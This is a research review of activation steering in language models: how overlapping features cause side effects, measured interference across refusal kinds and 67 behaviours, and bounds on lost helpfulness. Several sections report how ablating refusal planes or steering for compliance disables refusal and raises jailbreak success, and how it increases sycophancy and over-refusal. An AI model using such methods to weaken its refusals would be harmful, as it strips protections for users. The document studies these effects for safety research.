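In a real model, the minimum overlap is very small. With 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, the mean squared overlap must be at least 0.00022, which corresponds to a typical overlap (its square root) of about 0.015. Adding more features barely raises this minimum, because it never exceeds 1/d, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.016. Directions chosen at random have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/d, so a model can get close to the minimum without any special arrangement.

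With a typical overlap of 0.015, a push that changes the target feature's score by 10 changes another feature's score by about 0.15. Even if a behaviour depends on hundreds of features, their weighted sum is also a direction, and its overlap with the target should be about as small if the two are unrelated. A large side effect therefore requires either an overlap much larger than the shortage of dimensions alone would cause, or later layers that amplify a small overlap.

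### The dispute over neurons

Much of the evidence for superposition came from neurons. A neuron in a language model computes one number from the current activation, and the model adds that number times a fixed vector back to the activation. Anthropic (2023) judged neurons a poor unit for understanding a network because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, a vision model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition became the leading explanation for such polysemantic neurons. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time.

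In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) had one main job, and another 7% had two related jobs. These figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

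In the original InceptionV1, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller models used broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger model had several for different kinds of car. If superposition explained the hard-to-interpret neurons, smaller models should instead have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Cammarata thinks most neurons that still mix concepts do so because they extended to neighbouring ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

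Other studies support this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

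The sparsity result may not hold for every model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. As the models in Google's Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. The share was 7.8% in the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of this research is to anticipate problems in situations nobody has tried, so a neuron that looks clean on familiar text may be less reassuring.

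### What clean neurons would change

The vectors that neurons add to the activation would overlap even if every neuron represented only one feature. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer but only 4,096 numbers in each activation, so these vectors cannot all be perpendicular. By the bound above, their typical overlap is at least 0.013. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because features can be perpendicular without lining up with neurons. For example, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) have no overlap, but each of the two neurons responds to both features.

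The dispute matters more for predicting which behaviours an intervention will affect. If models pack unrelated features together, suppressing insults might affect an unrelated ability, such as playing chess. If features usually share a neuron because they are related, most side effects should appear in related behaviours, which a developer would think to check.

Even if a neuron has only one function, switching it off can have unexpected effects, because that function can serve unrelated purposes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching this neuron off to suppress advice on password cracking might make the model slightly worse at answering questions about the Bible. The effect would probably be small, since Shone and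 Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

A developer could also steer a model with neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that the fixed vectors of suitable neurons steer a model about as well as vectors from trained methods. If a neuron's function is easy to describe, its other uses should be easier to check before steering with it. The article also reports that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This suggests that fine-tuning, like steering, often acts on parts of the model that other behaviours also use.

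### Measured overlap between kinds of refusal

Researchers have measured overlaps far above the minimum. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied six chat models from Google, Meta and Mistral, with between 7 and 70 billion weights. The "behaviours" in their main experiment are refusals of five kinds of request: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexual, deceptive and against policy. They used 100 requests of each kind. They represented each behaviour by a plane in activation space instead of a single direction, and found the planes in four steps:

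1. They gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtracted one last-token activation from the other.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most.
3. They measured the refusal margin, which is the log-probability of the word "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". Across all five kinds, the two directions most closely correlated with the margin form the decision subspace.
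4. They removed the decision subspace from the differences. For each kind of request, the two directions along which the remaining differences varied most form its behaviour subspace.

The fourth step matters because every kind of refusal involves the same choice between refusing and complying, which would otherwise make them all look alike. If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in one plane, and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in another, the overlap is

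½ × [ (a₁·b₁)² + (a₁·b₂)² + (a₂·b₁)² + (a₂·b₂)² ]

Identical planes have an overlap of 1. The floor and a wall of a room share one direction, so their overlap is 1/2. Random planes in d dimensions have an average overlap of 2/d.

To test for side effects, Sharma and colleagues used projection to remove one kind's plane from the activations at a single layer, then measured how the refusal margin changed for every kind. A fall of 1 in the margin divides the odds of refusal by about 2.7. The table gives the average size of the changes, whether up or down, over the last 12 layers of the three smaller models.

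| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two kinds | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Overlap between random planes | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| Change in margin for the target kind | 4.06 | 5.03 | 3.11 |
| Change in margin for other kinds | 3.71 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Change after removing a random plane | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

The overlaps are hundreds of times larger than those between random planes, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain them. The interventions were also barely selective, with side effects more than 90% as large as the effect on the target. But all five behaviours are forms of refusal, so this much sharing is not surprising. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns in published jailbreak prompts and in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, but again compared categories within one behaviour. Testing whether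 suppressing refusal affects something quite different, such as honesty, requires a broader comparison, like the matrix of 67 behaviours in the next section.

### Why overlap predicts side effects poorly

The overlaps were large but only weakly predicted which side effects would be largest. The correlation between overlap and the size of the side effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, so overlap accounts for at most 18% of the variation. Among the larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and about 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern.

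Overlap is symmetric, but the side effects of removing each plane differ. The next table shows how the refusal margin changed in Gemma-2-9B when Sharma and colleagues removed each plane at the eighth layer, counting back from the output.

| Plane removed | Harmful requests | Copyright | Deceptive | Sexual | Against policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |
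| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Sexual | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |

Removing the against-policy plane divided the odds of refusing a harmful request by about 820, but removing the harmful plane divided the odds of refusing an against-policy request by only 1.2. The deceptive and sexual planes overlapped more than any other pair in this model (0.69). Yet removing the deceptive plane made the model much less likely to refuse sexual requests, while removing the sexual plane made it somewhat more likely to refuse deceptive ones.

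Each row of the table is nearly constant, so the effect depends mostly on which plane the researchers remove and much less on the kind of request the model then receives. Removing the harmful plane hardly changes refusal, even of harmful requests. The interventions seem to raise or lower the model's general tendency to refuse, so little variation remains for the overlap between two particular kinds of request to predict. The pattern is clearer with the jailbreak prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for sexual content lowered the refusal margin by about 4 in all eight categories, even though that plane had an overlap of at most 0.10 with any of the other seven.

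Sharma and colleagues suggest that a plane has larger effects if it lies at a small angle to the decision subspace. Their measurements support this only in part. In Gemma-2-9B, the deceptive plane is 75 degrees from the decision subspace and has some of the largest effects, while the copyright plane, at 37 degrees, has smaller ones. In Mistral-7B, the deceptive plane is the closest of the five, at 35 degrees, but removing it changes the margin by only about 0.5, compared with about 17 for the sexual plane, at 56 degrees. The paper's appendix on the larger models associates larger angles with stronger effects, which is the opposite of what the main text suggests.

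The measurements may also miss some of the relevant geometry. Sharma and colleagues calculated overlap after removing the decision subspace, but their interventions removed the original planes, which still contained that subspace. Before looking for directions, they also subtracted the average difference, which is the usual steering vector, so ordinary steering might have different side effects. They measured the probabilities of two words, not whether the model's full answers were harmful.

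The size of the side effects depended on how many directions the researchers removed. In Gemma-2-9B, removing one direction changed the target margin by 2.1 and the other margins by 1.2 on average. Removing two changed them by 4.3 and 3.8, and removing three changed them by 4.2 and 5.1. Removing the third direction therefore increased the side effects with no added benefit, so the side effects did not grow in fixed proportion to the benefit.

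### Linear gains and quadratic losses

Steering can also harm abilities unrelated to the target behaviour, such as answering questions about genetics. Wolf and colleagues derived bounds from two theorems, with a gain proportional to the steering strength r and a loss proportional to its square.

The first theorem measures alignment as B, the probability of a wanted answer minus the probability of an unwanted one. It assumes that steering moves the final activation by a distance λr, and that each unit of this distance raises the score of every wanted answer, relative to every unwanted one, by at least Δ. The odds of a wanted answer then grow by a factor of at least exp(Δλr). Rewriting the odds in terms of B gives

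B(r) ≥ tanh( ½Δλr + arctanh B(0) )

The paper states the theorem without the ½, but its proof includes it. Tanh rises almost linearly near zero and levels off at 1, so alignment improves roughly in proportion to r until most answers are the wanted ones.

The second theorem limits P, the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. The random noise that it assumes affects the scores of the T most likely tokens, where T is typically about ten. Apart from a small correction for unlikely tokens, the result is

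P(r) ≤ P(0) / [ P(0) + (1 − P(0)) × α × (1 + ½q²r²) ]

Here q measures how strongly steering disturbs unrelated answers, and α (at most ½) reflects slack in the proof. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is 80% for T = 10 tokens.

The square comes from the exponential function in softmax. Suppose noise raises the score of one wrong answer by x and lowers the score of another, equally likely one by x. Their combined weight rises from 2 to exp(x) + exp(−x), which is 2.01 for x = 0.1 and 2.04 for x = 0.2. The raised answer gains slightly more than the lowered one loses, and doubling the noise quadruples this difference.

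The table shows both bounds for a model that starts with 25% wanted answers and 60% correct answers, with Δλ = 1, q = 0.5 and α = ½.

| Steering strength r | Alignment B is at least | Correct answers are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 75% |
| 1 | −0.05 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 50% |

Without steering, the theorem's upper limit on correct answers is 75%, but the model gets only 60% right. The limit does not fall below 60% until r, the steering strength, reaches about 2.8, so the theorem does not prove that weaker steering reduces accuracy. In general, the theorem implies a loss only if r is greater than √2/q. The evidence that weak steering causes a small, quadratic loss therefore comes from experiments.

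### Evidence for the two theorems

Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the pretrained models away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat versions towards them. Alignment followed the predicted S-shaped curve as steering strength changed. The probability of a correct answer to multiple-choice questions on law, genetics and computer science was highest near zero strength and fell along a roughly parabolic curve on either side. Scores on a coding test followed a similar pattern. In Llama 2, a strength of 2.5 switched most answers between aligned and misaligned, and modestly reduced correct answers.

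However, they fitted the curves' parameters to the results. The fitted values of q were between 0.33 and 0.66, while direct measurements of the noise gave 0.1 to 0.4. The fitted values of Δλ were 0.5 to 3, several times larger than the direct measurements. The experiments therefore support the shape of the curves better than their exact size.

When Wolf and colleagues measured the noise across the ten most likely tokens, the changes in score were roughly normally distributed, and their spread grew in proportion to r. The evidence that steering separates wanted from unwanted answers was weaker. The theorem requires a minimum gap between every pair of answers, but they tested the gap between the averages of the two groups, on three harmful instructions for each model. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem that allows some low-probability exceptions.

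### What the theorems leave open

The quadratic law covers only tasks unrelated to the target behaviour. For related behaviours, the side effects of steering may grow as fast as the benefit. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, halving the strength of the projection reduced the effect on the target from 2.20 to 1.02 and the largest side effect from 2.50 to 1.10. Both fell by slightly more than half, so the weaker intervention was hardly more selective. Weaker steering may therefore protect a model's unrelated knowledge, such as genetics, but not its other refusals.

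The theorems also do not show that other methods must lose as much helpfulness. Wolf and colleagues point out that fine-tuning makes many small changes, based on several behaviours at once, so it need not add random noise to unrelated answers. They expect it to preserve helpfulness better than steering, but did not test this.

Even with steering, the amount of noise depends on the vector. Activations in Llama 2 13B have 5,120 dimensions. If a question has ten likely answers, a steering vector leaves their relative probabilities unchanged when its effect on the final activation is perpendicular to only nine directions, the differences between one answer's output vector and each of the others. A fixed vector is used for every question, so its effect cannot be perpendicular to all such directions at once. But it can be perpendicular to the ones that matter most, and several newer steering methods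 are designed to achieve this.

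## Measured side effects of activation steering

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others, though most changes are small. The broadest evidence comes from Ong and colleagues, who steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. These ranged from using analogies and asking clarifying questions to refusing borderline requests.

### A matrix of 67 behaviours

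For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept only vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left 52 for each of two Gemma models and 47 for a Qwen model. They tested each vector on 96 prompts chosen to give different behaviours a chance to appear. An angry customer, for example, gives a model the chance to show empathy. For each prompt, they sampled four answers at each of five steering strengths. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

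For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as steering strength increased. The size of a side effect is then

change in score = (average slope over all prompts) × (range of steering strengths)

The reported change covers the full range of steering strengths, from the strongest push away from the target behaviour to the strongest push towards it that still left the text coherent. If a score rises by 5 points per unit of strength and the strength runs from −0.02 to 0.02, the reported change is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points. A developer who steers an ordinary model in one direction would therefore see only about half of that.

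| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of behaviours with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Average number of side effects per vector | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant side effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That check covered just six combinations and one random seed, but the side effects were so much larger that chance is an unlikely explanation for them. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 0.1 points or more, so it would have missed many smaller ones.

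The largest side effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised initiative (volunteering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. Some behaviours were much easier to change without affecting others. In the same model, steering initiative significantly changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

The matrix is good evidence that interference is common, but it does not show how often interference makes a model worse. Adding examples to an answer, for instance, may please a student but seem tedious to an expert.

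### One pattern behind most of the changes

In all three models, a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Vectors that increase initiative also tend to increase examples and step-by-step teaching and to reduce short, punchy answers, while other vectors do the reverse. Many side effects are therefore part of the same shift towards either more elaborate or terser answers.

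A judge that scored long answers higher on everything could have produced this pattern by itself. Ong and colleagues checked for this by scoring unsteered answers, in which the main pattern explained only about 9–10% of the variance. Differences in length explained at most 19% of the variance in the matrix. The pattern therefore seems to come mainly from steering.

However, about half of the significant side effects are due more to other influences than to this pattern. In the Gemma models, other influences also accounted for most of the change in four core safety behaviours, so a developer who corrected a steered model's verbosity could still leave its safety behaviours changed.

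The scores depend heavily on the AI judge. A second judge from a different model family ranked answers very similarly (correlation 0.93), but two AI judges can make the same mistakes. One author also rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The author's ratings matched the judge's closely enough to meet a preset standard on only four behaviours, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent.

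### Predicting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to forecast the matrix from unsteered answers. For each behaviour j, they trained a probe, a vector rⱼ whose dot product with an activation estimates the judge's score. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation at a later layer from the one at the layer where steering takes place. If vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i, the forecast for behaviour j is

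(W vᵢ)·rⱼ

This formula allows the side effects between two behaviours to be asymmetric, as they often are. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose behaviours A and B have steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their probes are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and W leaves activations unchanged. Adding A's vector raises A's score by 1 and B's by 0.5. Adding B's vector raises B's score by 1 but lowers A's by 0.5. The similarity between the two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot predict both results.

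The forecasts were useful but rough. Their average rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the similarity between steering vectors. Among the 10% of side effects that the method forecast to be largest, it predicted the direction correctly 68–78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50–58% of the time. Similarity predicted the direction correctly for 66–75% of its own top 10%, and the difference from the forecasts was within the margin of error. The forecasts' clearer advantage is that they also cover behaviours with no working steering vector.

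The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is affected than on which is targeted. The affected behaviour explains 34–49% of the variation in size, while the target behaviour explains 5–15%. A list of the behaviours that earlier steering experiments had disturbed most therefore found large side effects better than the forecasts did. A developer could use such a list to decide what to test, and the forecasts to guess which way each behaviour will move.

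### Changes on safety tests

To tell whether side effects are harmful, researchers need tests on which some answers are clearly better than others. Siu and colleagues used 18 datasets covering refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral judgement. They tried five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, aiming to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias.

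They summarise each experiment with two numbers. If y is a test score before steering and y′ is the score afterwards, then

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over tests of the target behaviour

entanglement = √( average of (y′ − y)² over all other tests )

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. For instance, a rise from 80% to 85% is 5 of a possible 20 points, or a quarter. Entanglement measures the typical size of the side effects. If one other test score rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, entanglement is √((36 + 64)/2), or about 7 points. It would be the same if both had fallen, because squaring removes the sign. High entanglement means that other behaviours changed a lot, but not necessarily for the worse.

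Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, with average entanglement above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other two models. The social tests cover flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and encouraging users to become attached to the chatbot. In the worst case, a social score fell by 76%. Removing refusal made flattery and attempts to win users' attachment more common and lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%.

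Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. This fits Wolf and colleagues' prediction that weak steering does little damage to unrelated abilities. The choice of vectors may also have helped. Siu and colleagues excluded the most disruptive ones by discarding any setting that changed next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by more than a fixed amount. When they dropped this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

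Side effects also varied between models, so a vector that is safe in one model may not be safe in another. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers up to 28% to the left and another's up to 25% to the right. Removing refusal made Llama-3.1-8B much more willing to agree with toxic statements about social groups, but barely changed Qwen-2.5-7B's willingness to do so.

Some side effects were improvements. Two methods each improved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on factual questions by about half. One of them, which steers along the direction in which activations vary most, also improved some of the model's social behaviour and made it less likely to contradict a document it had been given. The other, which adds a difference-of-means vector, made the model contradict documents more often on the same test.

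The refusal experiments used steering to remove refusal, so they show the side effects of disabling a safety behaviour, not of strengthening one. Siu and colleagues did not test the reverse because adding the refusal vector is known to make models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. The hallucination and bias experiments are closer to what a developer would do to suppress a fault. Successful steering against hallucination usually, but not always, had few side effects. Steering against bias had little effect on bias itself, always achieving less than 20% of the possible improvement.

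The social results are also the least precise. Each social test has only about 110 prompts, and the AI judge agrees with people less often on these questions than on refusal or factual accuracy. The models wrote at most 64 tokens and had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to longer answers.

### Steering for harmless purposes

JSON steering increased compliance with harmful requests in Llama-2-7B and the other two models that Xiong and colleagues tested. Steering the models to be more compliant had a larger effect. On Llama-3-8B, compliance steering cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% but raised compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 38.5%.

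Xiong and colleagues derived the compliance vector from harmless requests, but it weakened refusal in general. This is less surprising than it looks, because the vector was a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The JSON vector is better evidence of a side effect, because nothing in its construction involved refusal.

Both vectors also made the models easier to attack. Against one automated attack, the success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 77% to about 89% with JSON steering and to 95% with compliance steering. The evidence from two other attacks is weaker, because JSON steering raised their success rates from 10% to 14% and from 20% to 26%, which is only two and three more successes in a sample of 50 requests.

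Steering for a purpose unrelated to refusal can also make a model safer. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple adversarial prompts, some vectors raised it by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

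A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect attack success. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised attack success, as one might expect, since it makes a model more agreeable. But steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it, as did steering towards cooperation with other AI systems. A developer who looked only at attack success might conclude that steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights had improved the model.

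Over-refusal moved in the opposite direction to attack success. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector, which raised attack success, reduced them. These two vectors seem to have changed how readily the models refused requests in general, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. This is a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it does not determine how much of one a developer must give up for the other.

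### Damage that ordinary tests miss

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found that when a model is steered to reduce over-refusal, checking that it still refuses harmful requests can be misleading. They tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights, and measured general abilities, refusal of plain harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests inside jailbreak prompts.

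All five methods had some safeguard against making the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Four included examples of correct refusals in their training data. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, computes one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, then removes from the first whatever it shares with the second. The table shows how this method changed each score, in percentage points. A higher safety score means fewer harmful answers, as judged by a model trained to detect them.

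| | Compliance with harmless requests | General knowledge | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9 | −1 | −3 | −25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +7 | −2 | +5 | −12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +28 | +2 | +1 | −9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +9 | 0 | +4 | −10 |

Almost all of the method's measured side effects appear in the last column. The other methods followed a similar pattern. Across all 20 combinations of model and method, safety on plain harmful requests changed by between −10 and +5 points, but safety on jailbreak prompts fell every time, by 5 to 30 points. General abilities mostly stayed intact. The main exception was a vector trained directly to produce compliant answers, which cut Qwen-2.5-7B's general-knowledge score from 62% to 33%.

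Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on the models' activations. Jailbreak prompts are written to make harmful requests look innocent, and these prompts lay close to harmless ones in a two-dimensional plot of the activations. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless prompts would therefore make it more likely to answer jailbreak prompts too. A developer could include jailbreak prompts when choosing the vector, but this might not protect the model against new kinds of attack.

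### The dispute over similarity to refusal

If steering vectors have side effects on safety because they overlap with the refusal direction, a developer could check a vector for danger by measuring how similar it is to that direction. Researchers disagree about whether this works.

In five of their six models, Li and colleagues found that the more closely a steering vector pointed along the refusal direction, the more it lowered attack success. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relationship. These figures come from one type of adversarial prompt, which Li and colleagues chose to report because it showed the clearest effect. They also rest on few vectors, only nine or ten for the smallest model, judging by its p-value.

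Ong and colleagues found no relationship between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on safety, as measured by refusal. Across about 50 vectors per model, the correlation between similarity and the change in refusal was between −0.10 and −0.02. Their data rule out a positive correlation much above 0.2.

The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference, because both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B and found correlations of −0.92 and −0.02. The prompts differed more. Li and colleagues used harmful requests inside adversarial prompts, which often leave a model close to the threshold between refusing and complying, so a small amount of steering can change the outcome. Ong and colleagues averaged over six sets of prompts, most of which gave the model little reason to refuse, and did not test the model under attack. Similarity may therefore predict how a model behaves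 under one kind of attack but not how strict it is in ordinary use. Nobody has yet tested this by running both sets of vectors on both sets of prompts.

Other results suggest that a vector's low similarity to a refusal direction is weak evidence of safety. Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and steered with what was left. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in attack success by only 15–25%. The remainder may overlap with other directions involved in refusal, or later layers may recreate the part that was removed. Partial orthogonalisation produces a direction perpendicular to the one for justified refusals, but safety on jailbreak prompts fell in all four models.

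Similarity is no better as a general predictor. Across all pairs of behaviours, the best of five similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in Ong and colleagues' matrix, and the best measure differed between models. The link between subspace overlap and side effects, described in the previous section, was similarly weak. Vectors with low similarity to the refusal direction still need testing, though high similarity is a reason to test more carefully.

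### Comparison with a conservation law

Under a conservation law, the weighted changes in behaviour would add up to zero for every steering vector, using weights set in advance. Weights chosen after seeing the data would not be evidence for the law, because weights that fit can always be found for a matrix like the one for Gemma-3-4B. It has 52 vectors and 67 behaviours, so making every sum zero means solving 52 linear equations with 67 unknown weights, which always has nonzero solutions, whatever the measurements are. None of these studies set weights in advance.

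The law also implies that two methods with the same benefit should do the same total harm elsewhere. The results show no sign of this. When Siu and colleagues removed refusal from Qwen-2.5-7B, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement ranged from 0.17 to 9.68 across the five methods. Entanglement counts improvements as well as losses, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The over-refusal study allows a more direct comparison because its scores distinguish better from worse. On a difficult set of harmless requests that sound harmful, ordinary difference-of-means steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance by 15 points, and partial orthogonalisation raised it by 57. Partial orthogonalisation also reduced safety slightly less, by 3 points rather than 4 on plain harmful requests and by 25 rather than 28 on jailbreak prompts. This fits a tradeoff that better methods can improve, and it is hard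 to reconcile with a fixed total of problems unless partial orthogonalisation made something else much worse.

Steering could still cause harm that these measurements miss. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the detection of harmful intent had no significant effect on 57 of the other 66 behaviours, but each could have changed by an amount too small to detect. If all 57 had worsened by 0.05 points, the total would be 2.85 points, more than twice the largest single side effect in that model. Small changes are more likely to go in both directions and partly cancel, but only a larger experiment could confirm that. The 67 behaviours also omit important ones, such as how a model acts as an agent over many steps.

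How these results depend on model size is also unclear. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering, but their evidence is mixed. Under one type of adversarial prompt, the average change in attack success grew steadily from 3 points in the smallest Qwen model to 18 in the largest. Under the other, it peaked at 21 points in the model with 14 billion weights and fell to 13 in the largest, which has 32 billion. On plain harmful requests, it was between 2 and 4 points at every size. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns of side effects in Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. None of these studies tested a model with more than 32 billion weights, so how steering affects the strongest current models is still unknown.

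## Steering methods that try to leave other behaviour unchanged

Several research groups have tried to build steering methods that do less damage for the same benefit, which would be impossible if a conservation law held. Some methods change the steering direction so that it disturbs other behaviour less, and others apply steering only to certain prompts or tokens.

### The least disturbing change

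Suppose a developer wants to change a behaviour's score by c, and the unit vector v is that behaviour's direction. Any change x to the activation works if v·x = c. Ordinary steering uses x = cv, which is the shortest such change but doesn't always disturb other behaviour the least.

To compare the options, the developer needs to measure how much each one disturbs the model's other features. A change x alters the score of another feature with direction f by f·x. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, but the model probably uses the directions along which ordinary activations are large. We can therefore measure disturbance as the average of (h·x)² over ordinary activations h. This equals xᵀMx, where M, the second-moment matrix, is the average of hhᵀ.

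To minimise the disturbance while keeping v·x = c, we set the gradient of xᵀMx − 2μ(v·x − c) to zero. This gives Mx = μv, so x is a multiple of M⁻¹v, and the requirement that v·x = c fixes the multiple:

x = c M⁻¹v / (vᵀM⁻¹v)

The disturbance is then c²/(vᵀM⁻¹v), compared with c² × vᵀMv for ordinary steering.

For example, let M have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that ordinary activations have a typical size of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Let v = (1, 1)/√2. Ordinary steering changes the activation by 0.71c along each axis, with a disturbance of 5c². The best change is (0.14c, 1.27c), with a disturbance of 1.8c². It is 28% longer than the ordinary change but disturbs less because it is mostly along the second axis, where ordinary activations are smaller.

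Both disturbances grow with the square of c, like the loss of helpfulness in the analysis by Wolf and colleagues. The better method reduces the multiplier on c² from 5 to 1.8, but it doesn't help if v lies along one of M's axes. For example, if v = (1, 0), the disturbance is at least 9c² whatever the developer does.

### When the cost can be zero

The disturbance can be zero unless v lies entirely within the dimensions used by the activations a developer wants to protect. For example, if M has 9 and 0 on its diagonal, the change (0, 1.41c) moves the target by c and disturbs nothing. A thousand protected activations with 4,096 numbers each leave at least 3,096 dimensions unused.

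Even when zero is possible, the change may have to be very long. If the part of v in the unused dimensions has a length of 0.1, the change must be ten times as long as ordinary steering. A change that large could have effects in later layers that this linear calculation ignores. Prompts outside the developer's sample may also use the dimensions that the sample leaves unused.

### Perpendicular vectors that still interfere

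The simplest precaution, used in partial orthogonalisation, is to make the steering vector perpendicular to the direction of one other behaviour, so that the calculated disturbance to that behaviour is zero.

*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested this by making the vectors for two behaviours perpendicular at every layer. Steering still produced the target behaviour, but it could also still produce the other, so overlap between the vectors does not fully explain the interference. One possible reason is that the direction that induces a behaviour can differ from the one that predicts it, as in the previous section's toy example.

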